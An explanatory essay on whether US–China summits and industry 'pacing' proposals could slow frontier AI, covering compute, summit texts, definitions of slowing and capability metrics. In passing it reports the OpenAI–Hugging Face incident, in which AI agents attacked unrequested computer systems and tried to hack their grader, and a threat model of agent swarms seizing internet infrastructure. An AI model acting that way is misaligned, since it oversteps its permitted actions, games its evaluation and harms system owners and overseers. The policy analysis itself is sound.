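# Can US–China Summits Change the Pace of Frontier AI Development, and What Would "Slowing Down" Mean?

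## Who sets the pace of frontier AI, and what a leaders' summit can decide

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whether or not the public can use them. A few companies build them, nearly all in the United States and China. The best-known American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the Chinese ones include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. In 2026 President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and AI came up each time. That autumn the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke in favour of developing AI more slowly.

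Whether a meeting of two leaders could change how quickly frontier models improve depends on who controls what goes into a model and on what a summit text obliges anyone to do.

### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier model starts as a very large neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer feeds it an enormous amount of text and adjusts the numbers to improve its predictions of what comes next. Engineers track this with pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) as a measure of how well the raw model compresses the information in text. Compression and prediction are the same skill, since text the model can already predict doesn't need to be stored.

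The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to Kaplan, models learn in this stage to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants. Pretraining loss does not measure these improvements. A company could therefore improve its finished models without changing its pretraining, which makes it harder to limit progress by limiting pretraining.

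The second stage may account for a good deal of recent progress. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, and that the change roughly coincided with a growing focus on reinforcement learning. The timing is weak evidence, though, because developers were also buying far more chips in those years.

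Developers don't get either stage right the first time. Much of their research consists of experiments in which somebody has an idea for a better training method, writes the code, tries it on a smaller model, and keeps the change if it helps.

### The three inputs

Compute is the computing power a developer uses to train models, run experiments, and run models for customers and its own staff. Algorithmic progress means better methods that reach the same capability with less compute. Research labour is the work of finding those methods, and until recently people did all of it.

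AI systems now do a growing part of the work of developing AI. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. By September, Anthropic was saying that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

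An outside estimate followed in November from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Its researchers interviewed Anthropic's staff and analysed internal data that the company supplied over about eleven weeks. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at "well specified tasks" around twice as fast as a year earlier, and that help from AI explained much of the speedup, according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Readers must take much of this on trust. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the researchers disclose that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence they had found most informative, and that much of the redacted material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

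Labour and compute depend on each other. Researchers who lack compute have no way to test their ideas, and chips are of little use until somebody thinks of a good experiment for them, as Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out. Tadepalli borrows a formula for this from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{research labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{R\&D compute})^{0.45}$$

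Under this formula, ten times the labour with the same compute gives only about 3.5 times the progress, while ten times as much of both gives ten times the progress. The exponents are one of several possible modelling choices, and Tadepalli's main result does not depend on them.

That result concerns how much of Anthropic's acceleration the AI systems caused. METR's answer was 80%. Tadepalli thinks this too high: a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has every reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and part of the gain then belongs to the extra chips. With this correction AI's share falls below half. The dispute matters for governments because chips are physical objects that officials can count, license or withhold, whereas AI research labour happens inside a company's own data centres. (The division is less clean than it sounds, since AI researchers run on chips too.)

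The growing role of AI in its own development is also the main reason the question of pace became pressing in 2026. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, chiefly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, a feedback loop called recursive self-improvement. His other reason for concern about the pace was the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the grader that was scoring them. He argued that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two had become worth having by 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dialled back the company's development the same month, according to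 ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). At the Washington summit, Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump had told reporters earlier that month.

### Who controls the inputs

In the United States, companies control most of them. They own or rent the data centres, employ the researchers, keep their methods secret, and decide how to split compute between research and customers. Outsiders learn of that split only when a company chooses to publish it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* attempts to start doing so. It covers how compute is allocated, how much of the research AI performs, and how well staff oversee AI agents.

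The Trump administration has encouraged the companies to police themselves on safety, as Chan and Huamani note. In June, Amodei was still asking for Trump's executive order on AI to go further and require testing for the gravest risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

Chips are different because both governments intervene directly in the trade, and either can block it without the other's consent. The American company Nvidia designs the leading AI chips and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them. The US Commerce Department decides through export licences which chips may go to China, and the Chinese state controls whether Chinese companies may buy them. Trump signalled in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and the Commerce Department reportedly licensed some Chinese buyers. But none of the chips had reportedly arrived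 by the time of the Beijing summit because the Chinese Communist Party restricted purchases, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS.

Neither government has comparable control over methods. CSIS notes that three major American developers have reported "distillation" attacks, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a rival's and so acquires some of the rival's capability without paying for the research behind it. Chip controls may also become less effective over time. Chinese commentators expect further curbs to push their country's firms towards self-sufficiency, according to a July report in Asia Times (2026), and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, makes much the same argument against the controls.

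China's developers are also companies, and the H200 case suggests that the Party can tell them what not to buy. It is unclear whether it could as easily tell them how fast to do research. CSIS judged that, as of May, neither government had even a comprehensive domestic framework for winning the commercial race while managing the security threats from advanced models.

### What leaders can produce

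One summit can produce several kinds of outcome. After the September summit, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) listed what the two sides had agreed. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the list included a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Trump's preferred term for AI), a communication channel for AI incidents, and recommendations for better tariff treatment of $30 billion of goods in each direction. None of these is a treaty, and they differ considerably in whom they affect.

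| Outcome | What it contains | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Joint statement | Shared wording on aims or principles | Nobody in law; a leader who ignores it may lose some credibility |
| Dialogue | A promise that officials will meet | Nobody in law |
| Communication channel | A line for reporting incidents or asking about them | Nobody in law, unless a binding agreement creates it |
| Trade bargain | Tariff cuts, licences or purchases in exchange for others | Often neither state in law, but the tariff orders and licences that carry it out bind importers and exporters |
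| Executive agreement | Commitments that the US president makes without the Senate's consent | Both states, under international law |
| Ratified treaty | Commitments that two-thirds of the US Senate has approved | Both states, under international law; US courts can also enforce the parts that need no further legislation |

Whether a text is legally binding depends on whether the parties meant it to be. Under US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, a document with only political or moral weight is not an international agreement. The regulation's example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which the leaders of thirty-five states signed. Governments often prefer nonbinding texts. *Non-Legally Binding Exchanges and Instruments*, a US government submission to the UN's International Law Commission, cites their flexibility and the small amount of procedure they need as advantages.

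Mulligan (2023) writes in *International Law and Agreements*, a guide for the US Congress, that such texts can still create moral and political pressure to comply. But they don't change existing legal powers, so a joint statement would not give any American official new authority to stop a training run.

Unlike non-binding agreements, binding ones create legal obligations for states, but not necessarily for companies. International law does not distinguish between executive agreements and treaties, so China could hold the United States to either. (In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies treaties.) Many provisions in both kinds of agreement are "non-self-executing", which means, as Mulligan explains, that American courts cannot enforce them until Congress passes a law to carry them out. A promise to hold back AI training would very likely be non-self-executing,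 so even after a two-thirds vote in the Senate, OpenAI or Anthropic might have no new legal duty until Congress passed such a law.

It can also be hard to establish what the leaders agreed. In their accounts of the Beijing summit, both sides claimed "stability" but meant different things by it, according to Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. The Chinese government announced an AI dialogue after that meeting, while the American government at first did not. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai still credited the summit with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks, and by September the White House had added the dialogue to its own list. After Shenzhen, the American public learned from a television interview with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that the two presidents wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use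 AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Congress's one tool for obtaining the texts is the Case-Zablocki Act, amended in 2022. It requires the Secretary of State to send Congress the text of new international agreements every month, along with non-binding instruments likely to have a significant effect on foreign policy. The chair or the senior minority member of either foreign-affairs committee can demand other non-binding texts by letter. The senior Democrat on the Senate committee did this in April 2025 over detention arrangements with El Salvador and received the documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). However, the law exempts non-binding instruments made under the Defense Department's authority, which might well include an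 understanding about military AI.

### From a summit text to the speed of research

Suppose two leaders agree to halve the compute that developers may spend on experiments. (They have agreed nothing like it.) For that promise to change the speed of frontier AI, meaning how much the capability of the best models rises per unit of time, a chain of steps has to hold:

1. Text: the wording is specific enough that both sides could recognise a breach.
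2. National order: each government turns the wording into a law, a licence condition or an instruction.
3. Company behaviour: developers run fewer experiments, instead of giving the same experiments another name.
4. Inputs: the compute, methods and labour available for frontier research shrink, or grow more slowly.
5. Speed: the models improve more slowly than they otherwise would have.
6. Measurement: somebody can detect the difference.

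The steps do not always come in this order. Under a deal on chip exports, a national order would change the supply of inputs almost directly, without any developer's agreement. The presidents have not settled this issue. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that AI chips and export controls were still in dispute at Shenzhen.

Companies can also act before governments do. Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each company, a step Anthropic has committed to on its own. The second step is common limits among developers in democratic countries, and the third is coordination with authoritarian governments. He warns that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law can restrict agreements among rivals to limit their work. If so, a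 national government could help by permitting that coordination.

The fourth step can fail even if everyone complies. In the formula Tadepalli uses, halving the compute for experiments cuts software progress by about 27%, and a 76% increase in research labour would offset the loss. Hiring that many human researchers would take years, but adding AI researchers could be much quicker if the developer has chips to run them on that the limit does not cover.

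An agreement's effect is also hard to measure, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Anthropic expects its published figures to shift if developers coordinate on pacing, but a new generation of chips or a change in the company's plans could shift them too.

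## What "slowing down" can mean: level, speed and acceleration

Before anyone can measure an agreement's effect, the parties have to decide what "slowing down" means. It can mean that AI improves more slowly next year than it does now, or that it improves faster than it does now but more slowly than it would have without an agreement. People in the 2026 debate use the phrase both ways and often misunderstand each other as a result.

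### Three quantities and five kinds of slowing

The capability level $C(t)$ is how able the best models are at time $t$ on a stated scale, which for now can be the Epoch Capabilities Index. The speed is the derivative $C'(t)$, in index points per year. The acceleration is the second derivative $C''(t)$, which is how fast the speed changes, in points per year per year.

In a car, these would be the distance travelled, the speedometer reading and, roughly, how hard the driver presses the pedal. A driver who eases from full to half throttle can still be gaining speed. Likewise, as long as $C''$ is above zero, AI improves faster each year than the year before, even after a large reduction in $C''$.

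At least five different things go by the name of slowing down:

- A halt, or pause: $C' = 0$ for some period, and the best models stay as good as they are.
- A return to an earlier speed: $C'$ falls to some lower value and stays there.
- A cap at today's speed: $C'$ may not rise above its present value.
- Slower growth in speed: $C''$ is still positive but smaller than it would have been.
- A one-off delay: everything happens as before but $d$ months later, so that $C(t)$ becomes $C(t-d)$.

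A halt is one way to cause a delay, though the two need not be equally long.

Slowing can also mean shifting people and money from riskier projects to other ones, which does not fit on a single scale. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) counts this as slowing, along with a general loss of speed and a stop to particular kinds of work until researchers are confident of their safety. After such a shift, an index might keep rising at the same speed while the dangerous skills improved less, and someone worried about those skills could reasonably call that a slowdown.

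### How much time each would buy

The following numbers are an illustration and nobody's forecast. Suppose that governments worry about models 56 index points above today's best. Epoch AI's index has lately risen by about 14 points a year, and at that speed the models arrive in 4 years. At 28 points a year they arrive in 2. Now suppose that the speed is 28 today and doubles every year, because AI systems do more and more of the research. The points gained after $t$ years are then

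$$\int_0^t 28\cdot 2^{s}\,ds = \frac{28}{\ln 2}\left(2^{t}-1\right)$$

which reaches 56 when $2^t = 1 + 2\ln 2 \approx 2.39$, or after about 1.25 years. If the speed doubles only every two years, the same calculation gives about 1.5 years.

We assume that the yearly doubling happens if nobody intervenes. The table shows how many months each kind of slowing adds before models reach the 56-point mark, and the same figures for a nearer and a farther target.

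| Kind of slowing | Months bought, target 14 points away | Months bought, target 56 points away | Months bought, target 112 points away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed doubles every two years instead of every year | 0.4 | 3 | 7 |
| Speed capped at 28 | 0.8 | 9 | 25 |
| Speed returns to 14 | 7 | 33 | 73 |
| Six-month halt | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Halving the growth in speed delays the 56-point target by only three months. Both paths start at 28 points a year, and models reach the target before the paths diverge much.

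A six-month halt delays the target by six months, however far away it is. For a nearby danger, that is far better than a cap on acceleration, which gives a delay of less than a month. For the distant target, the cap gives a delay of about two years, four times as long as the halt. So two people who disagree about whether to pause or to limit acceleration may actually disagree about how near the danger is.

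The estimate that a six-month halt causes a six-month delay assumes that developers resume at the speed at which they stopped. If chips and methods kept improving during the halt (the problem called overhang), and research resumed at about 40 points a year, the speed it would have reached anyway, the halt would delay the 56-point target by slightly under three months.

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks while other research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the resulting delay in dangerous capabilities at a median of two or three days. The estimate comes from a model built by Lifland's AI forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. Lifland thinks the figure is a little too low, but even several times that would be much less than six weeks.

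### A different scale, a different answer

METR, the evaluator that studied Anthropic's acceleration, also tracks the length of software tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says this length has been doubling roughly every seven months.

Suppose it goes from 4 hours to 8 in seven months and from 8 to 16 in the next seven. It is correct to say that progress is accelerating when measured in hours, since the gain rose from 4 hours to 8, and also that its acceleration is zero when measured in doublings, since there was one in each period.

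The choice between counting hours and counting doublings would matter a great deal to a developer under a cap. Suppose the best model has gone from 4 hours to 8 in seven months, and a new rule holds everyone to that speed. If the rule measures speed in hours added, models may reach 12 hours after another seven months and 16 after fourteen. If it measures speed in doublings, they may reach 16 and then 32, as they would have on the existing trend without the rule.

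A steady rise on an index can reflect exponential growth in the same way. The Institute for Progress notes that, as of August 2026, Epoch AI's benchmarking showed no recent speedup, although the task lengths were growing exponentially. Both can be true if each index point corresponds to a fixed percentage increase in task length, because a straight line on the index is then an exponential curve in hours.

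Some statements do survive a change of scale. Let $D = f(C)$ be any other scale that ranks models in the same order, with $f$ smooth and its slope $f'$ always positive. Then

$$D' = f'(C)\,C' \qquad\text{and}\qquad D'' = f'(C)\,C'' + f''(C)\,(C')^2$$

When $C'$ is zero, $D'$ is too, so a halt on one scale is a halt on all of them. The date a model first reaches a given level is also the same on every scale. But because of the extra term in $D''$, progress that is steady on one scale can be accelerating on another, or the reverse. A promise to stay at "today's speed" therefore has no definite meaning until the parties pick a scale.

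AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* avoids this problem by defining pacing as moderating *when* AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given country or in the world. Somebody still has to judge whether a particular model has reached that level. The total delay also doesn't show at what stage of AI development the extra months fall. The paper treats this as important and favors having the extra time late, when AIs are more dangerous but also more useful for safety research.

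### From a pause to "pacing"

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter whose signers called on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The labs did not pause. By the definitions above, the signers wanted a halt only at the frontier, since anyone with a weaker model could have kept catching up.

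Amodei still thinks 2023 was too early. Alignment means getting a model's goals and behaviour to match what its developers intend, and he compares working on it using that year's models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

The institute's 2025 statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything) until certain conditions hold, with no fixed end date. *AISN 65 measuring automation and superintelligence* reported over 50,000 signers. The prohibition would cap the level of AI capability but allow any speed or acceleration below that cap.

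In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a more flexible ceiling. According to Kaplan's summary, labs would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each lab would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone, so a lab whose ability improved quickly enough would never have to stop.

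By then most of the industry had replaced the word "pause" with "pacing". The change goes back to *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The signers included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and there were more than 1,200 of them by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The Institute for Progress later put the number at over 1,300.

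The signers' request is narrower than many accounts of it. In the full text, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they warn that companies and countries are under competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They don't ask anyone to slow down now, although CNN reported that they had urged the government to slow the pace of AI. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

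So the statement is a request for the means to choose among the five headings later, and does not itself belong under any of them. People could sign it with quite different choices in mind, as three signers from OpenAI did. Dean Ball did not know whether lowering the rate of development would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for doing so. Leo Gao wrote that humanity must coordinate to slow down to survive. Micah Carroll thought that even an indefinite ban might become urgent.

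The signers are also a minority of the industry. Andrew Trask, in a count that Mowshowitz reproduces, estimates that about 10% of Anthropic's employees signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, using headcounts from LinkedIn. Senior people signed at a much higher rate.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, found the statement too soft. If engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapse, Soares argued, officials would close it at once, and nobody would begin a joint statement by mentioning better commutes. Mowshowitz replies that getting so many signatures required vague wording. He is probably right, but the vagueness means that the signatures are evidence of widespread worry and rather weak evidence of support for any particular limit.

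### How fast is a "paced" frontier?

Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes a car analogy from Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, that distinguishes pausing from pacing. Pausing means stepping on the brakes, while pacing means not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least until the driver can turn the engine off. Pacing also means keeping the brakes in working order.

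In the terms used here, Eth's pause brings $C'$ to zero, while pacing rules out an enormous $C''$. A car that sped up from 65 to 130 would therefore pass Eth's test for pacing. Similarly, Ball says outright that progress would still be much faster than today's under the temporary slowdown that Ball and most of the signers Ball knows have in mind.

Some people consider the rocket engine an exaggeration, but others expect acceleration on that scale. Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, expects that once AI does all the research, a jump like the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 will come at least every 24 hours instead of every three to six months. That would be a 90- to 180-fold increase in speed, and Eth's car speeds up about 150-fold. Neither figure is based on a measurement, but they illustrate how large an acceleration some supporters of pacing are trying to prevent, and why they can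 call a doubling of today's speed "slow".

Amodei's September essay is harder to classify. He writes that we "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", which sounds like a lower $C'$. But he adds that progress "will still seem fast" and that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Under his proposal, companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He doesn't specify a target speed or a baseline.

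It does name an amount of time, the extra year or two that Amodei wants before models reach critical levels. In the illustration above, reaching the 56-point mark a year later would require holding the speed to about 25 points a year, a little below the starting 28. Reaching it two years later would require about 17. Both speeds are above the recent trend of 14, so with these invented numbers it is possible to "slow the pace" and have progress "still seem fast." That might not be true with a lower acceleration or a nearer target.

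He sees the matter as urgent because he worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly aligned as the one in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. If his timing is right, the left-hand column of the table matters most, and in that column, measures that only limit acceleration have almost no effect.

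Altman had already said in July that it might be necessary to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society could harden itself against new capabilities (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In September he endorsed Amodei's essay, replying, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (quoted in Reece, *Pacing the frontier*, 2026).

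Amodei (2026) makes the idea more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and asks for legislation that includes a "speed limit". This is a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve its future models. The rule would lengthen each turn of the feedback loop that makes $C'$ grow, but it would not cap $C'$, so the name is slightly misleading. Lifland estimates that the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's own 14-day trial version would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept it up throughout.

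The Institute for Progress complains that "pacing" is a vague term that could cover many policies, and the range of proposals above supports that complaint. In a shorter version of the argument, Fist and Khan, two of the think tank's staff, add that slowing frontier AI would be a drastic step given the benefits at stake. The institute itself defines pacing as an if-then rule. Analysts first specify which kinds of automated AI research would pose severe risks, and at what threshold. If a company crosses the threshold, the government gives it incentives to move chips and staff from that work to either spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer.

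The institute says capabilities might still improve much faster under this rule than they do today. The rule therefore resembles Grace's shift of effort, combined with a limit on acceleration that applies only in an emergency. It is clearer than Amodei's first essay about what would trigger a slowdown and where the resources would go. But the institute leaves the hard part, setting the thresholds, for later analysis.

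### Who should do the pacing

Some critics care less about how "slowing down" is defined than about who defines it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei is sincere but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when he called for it to slow down, and that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". In Karpf's view, the proposals all benefit Anthropic, and the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. Karpf thinks outside evaluators invited by the company itself are more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron, than like bank supervisors, who have the force of government behind them.

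Amodei's sequel, which came out ten weeks later, answers part of this. He now wants Congress to make the safeguards compulsory, and wants the government to be able to block releases and internal training. He would also let states pass stricter laws and leave companies liable for the harm they cause, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed the July statement, likewise thinks democratic processes should set the pace rather than individual labs.

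The rest of Karpf's objection still stands, because a company is still drafting the rules it would have to follow. Mowshowitz, who supports pacing, adds that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to set a good example to its competitors, and so induces them to race too. A slower frontier could still be a good idea, since a proposal can be both self-serving and correct. These objections matter most for the details, because whoever chooses the scale and the baseline can make the same cap severe or meaningless, as the example of the task lengths shows.

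### Objections from those who want a halt

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines a car driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In the analogy, Amodei proposes slowing to 50 km/h, which Häggström revised to 85 after reading the sequel, while the right response is to stop the car. Häggström also calculates that if six more generations of models separate today's AI from one that nobody can stop, the 14-day waits add up to 84 days.

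The analogy shows why speed might be the wrong thing to bargain over. If the edge is at a fixed place and nobody can see it, driving slowly only delays the accident. But the analogy assumes the fog never lifts. Amodei argues that it does, because current models are a "gold mine" of insight into what goes wrong, and researchers who have more time with them will see further ahead. The main dispute is whether a year or two is enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international deal.

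Senator Bernie Sanders, who also wants a halt, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta after the Hugging Face incident to remind them that each company had said it would pause or halt development if its safeguards could not keep up. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving rejected the usual excuse that no company can stop alone. He thought the danger had grown so great that stopping was rational for any single lab, and that if one lab stopped, it would be easier for the next to do so. Mowshowitz did not agree with Irving at the time, but was "a lot less confident" in his disagreement than two weeks earlier.

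### Objections to slowing at all

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, recounts that Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed with Amodei's September essay and that Washington then called the idea a hoax. On the day of the July statement, Mark Zuckerberg had complained that the rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and his chief scientist signed the statement that same day.

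Grace had collected the more substantial objections to slowing down years earlier. Some people hold that the careful developers would slow down and the reckless ones would win, or that coordinating so many parties is hopeless. Others think that delay is futile because the danger would still arrive a few years later, or that faster progress now makes later progress smoother and safer.

Grace lists valuable technologies that societies have held back. One is human cloning, which very few people pursue anywhere, even though countries have no explicit agreement about it. Another is vaccines against strep A. American regulators banned human trials of them from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban shows that governments can slow a technology for decades, and suggests that they can do so when they shouldn't.

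Delaying benefits such as medical cures is the most serious objection to pacing, and supporters of pacing feel it too. Amodei's father died of a disease a few years before a cure arrived. The Institute for Progress answers that limiting automated AI research need not slow innovation overall, because the same chips and people could apply existing AI to medicine and other fields. It adds that safety may be a precondition for sustained fast progress. Rao (2026) summarizes this second argument in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." That could prove true, but both arguments would justify a cap more easily than a halt of any length.

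Grace suspects that people who call slowing down futile tend to treat any temporary delay as worthless. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* similarly argues that even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference, but it adds that advocates of restraint should accept that the trade-offs may weigh against the options actually available.

Mowshowitz observes that opponents of pacing want AI to go "fast", but the future they describe is often slower than the one supporters would call paced. The two sides disagree less about how fast AI should progress than about how fast it will. Someone who expects progress to stay at 28 points a year loses nothing by agreeing to a cap at that rate, while someone who expects the rate to double every year would expect the cap to delay the 56-point mark by nine months.

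That leaves some room for a bargain. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that sceptics might accept its proposed rule limiting companies to older models for AI research, because the rule would have little effect if rapid self-improvement never came.

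## How the pace is measured, and how large a change would show

Researchers can't measure a model's capability level directly, so they infer it from test scores, the length of the tasks the model can finish, or how well it predicts text. In late 2026, estimates of how much AI progress had sped up ranged from barely at all to sevenfold, depending on the measure.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark works as a measure only for a while. At first every model scores close to zero on it and later every model scores close to 100%. Only in between does it separate strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks using item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare candidates who sat different papers. In its basic form, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

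$$s_{mb} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $a_b$ is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Software finds the values that best fit all the known scores. The models need not all be tested on the same benchmarks, according to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, so an old model that nobody runs any more can be placed on the same scale as a new one.

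The size of a point is arbitrary, since doubling every $C$ and $D$ and halving every $a$ leaves the expected scores unchanged. The trend gives the points meaning. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Epoch AI soon reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

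Epoch AI also noted that Fable's score beat the earlier trend. In August, Epoch's benchmarking had shown no recent speedup, so Fable's score may be the first public sign of one. It is a weak sign, because a score can easily land a few points off a trend line without any change in speed.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) suggests that the way benchmarks and models are developed may also push the index's scores towards straight lines, even if underlying progress is speeding up or slowing down. Benchmark designers write new tests to suit the latest models, and developers train their models with the benchmarks in mind.

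### Task time horizons

METR's measure uses hours instead of points. People with the right skills attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records or estimates how long each task takes them. Models then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time a task takes people. The model's 50% time horizon is the task time at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon works the same way and is shorter. A model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks of this kind that take a person 12 hours. It doesn't necessarily work for 12 hours itself, and it can't do everything a person does in that time.

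The measure worked well while the models were weak, but by early 2026 they were close to the top of its scale. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. That interval covers 3.6 doublings, or about two years of progress at the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months. METR's task set contained few very long tasks, and for many of those METR had only guessed how long a person would need. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too conservative.

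METR has revised the tasks twice. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, and the new figures mostly fell within the old confidence intervals. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

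The November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but results are weaker on tasks that need judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

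The time horizon may overstate the speed of AI progress in general. Reinforcement learning and automatic testing both work best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, so the time horizon measures progress on the kind of work where models improve fastest.

### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss needs no tasks at all. The evaluator takes text that the model has never seen, goes through it one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes the rest of the calculation, which averages the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

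$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Researchers also call this the log-perplexity. A value of 0.9 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of $e^{-0.9}$, or about 41%. At 0.7, the probability is about 50%.

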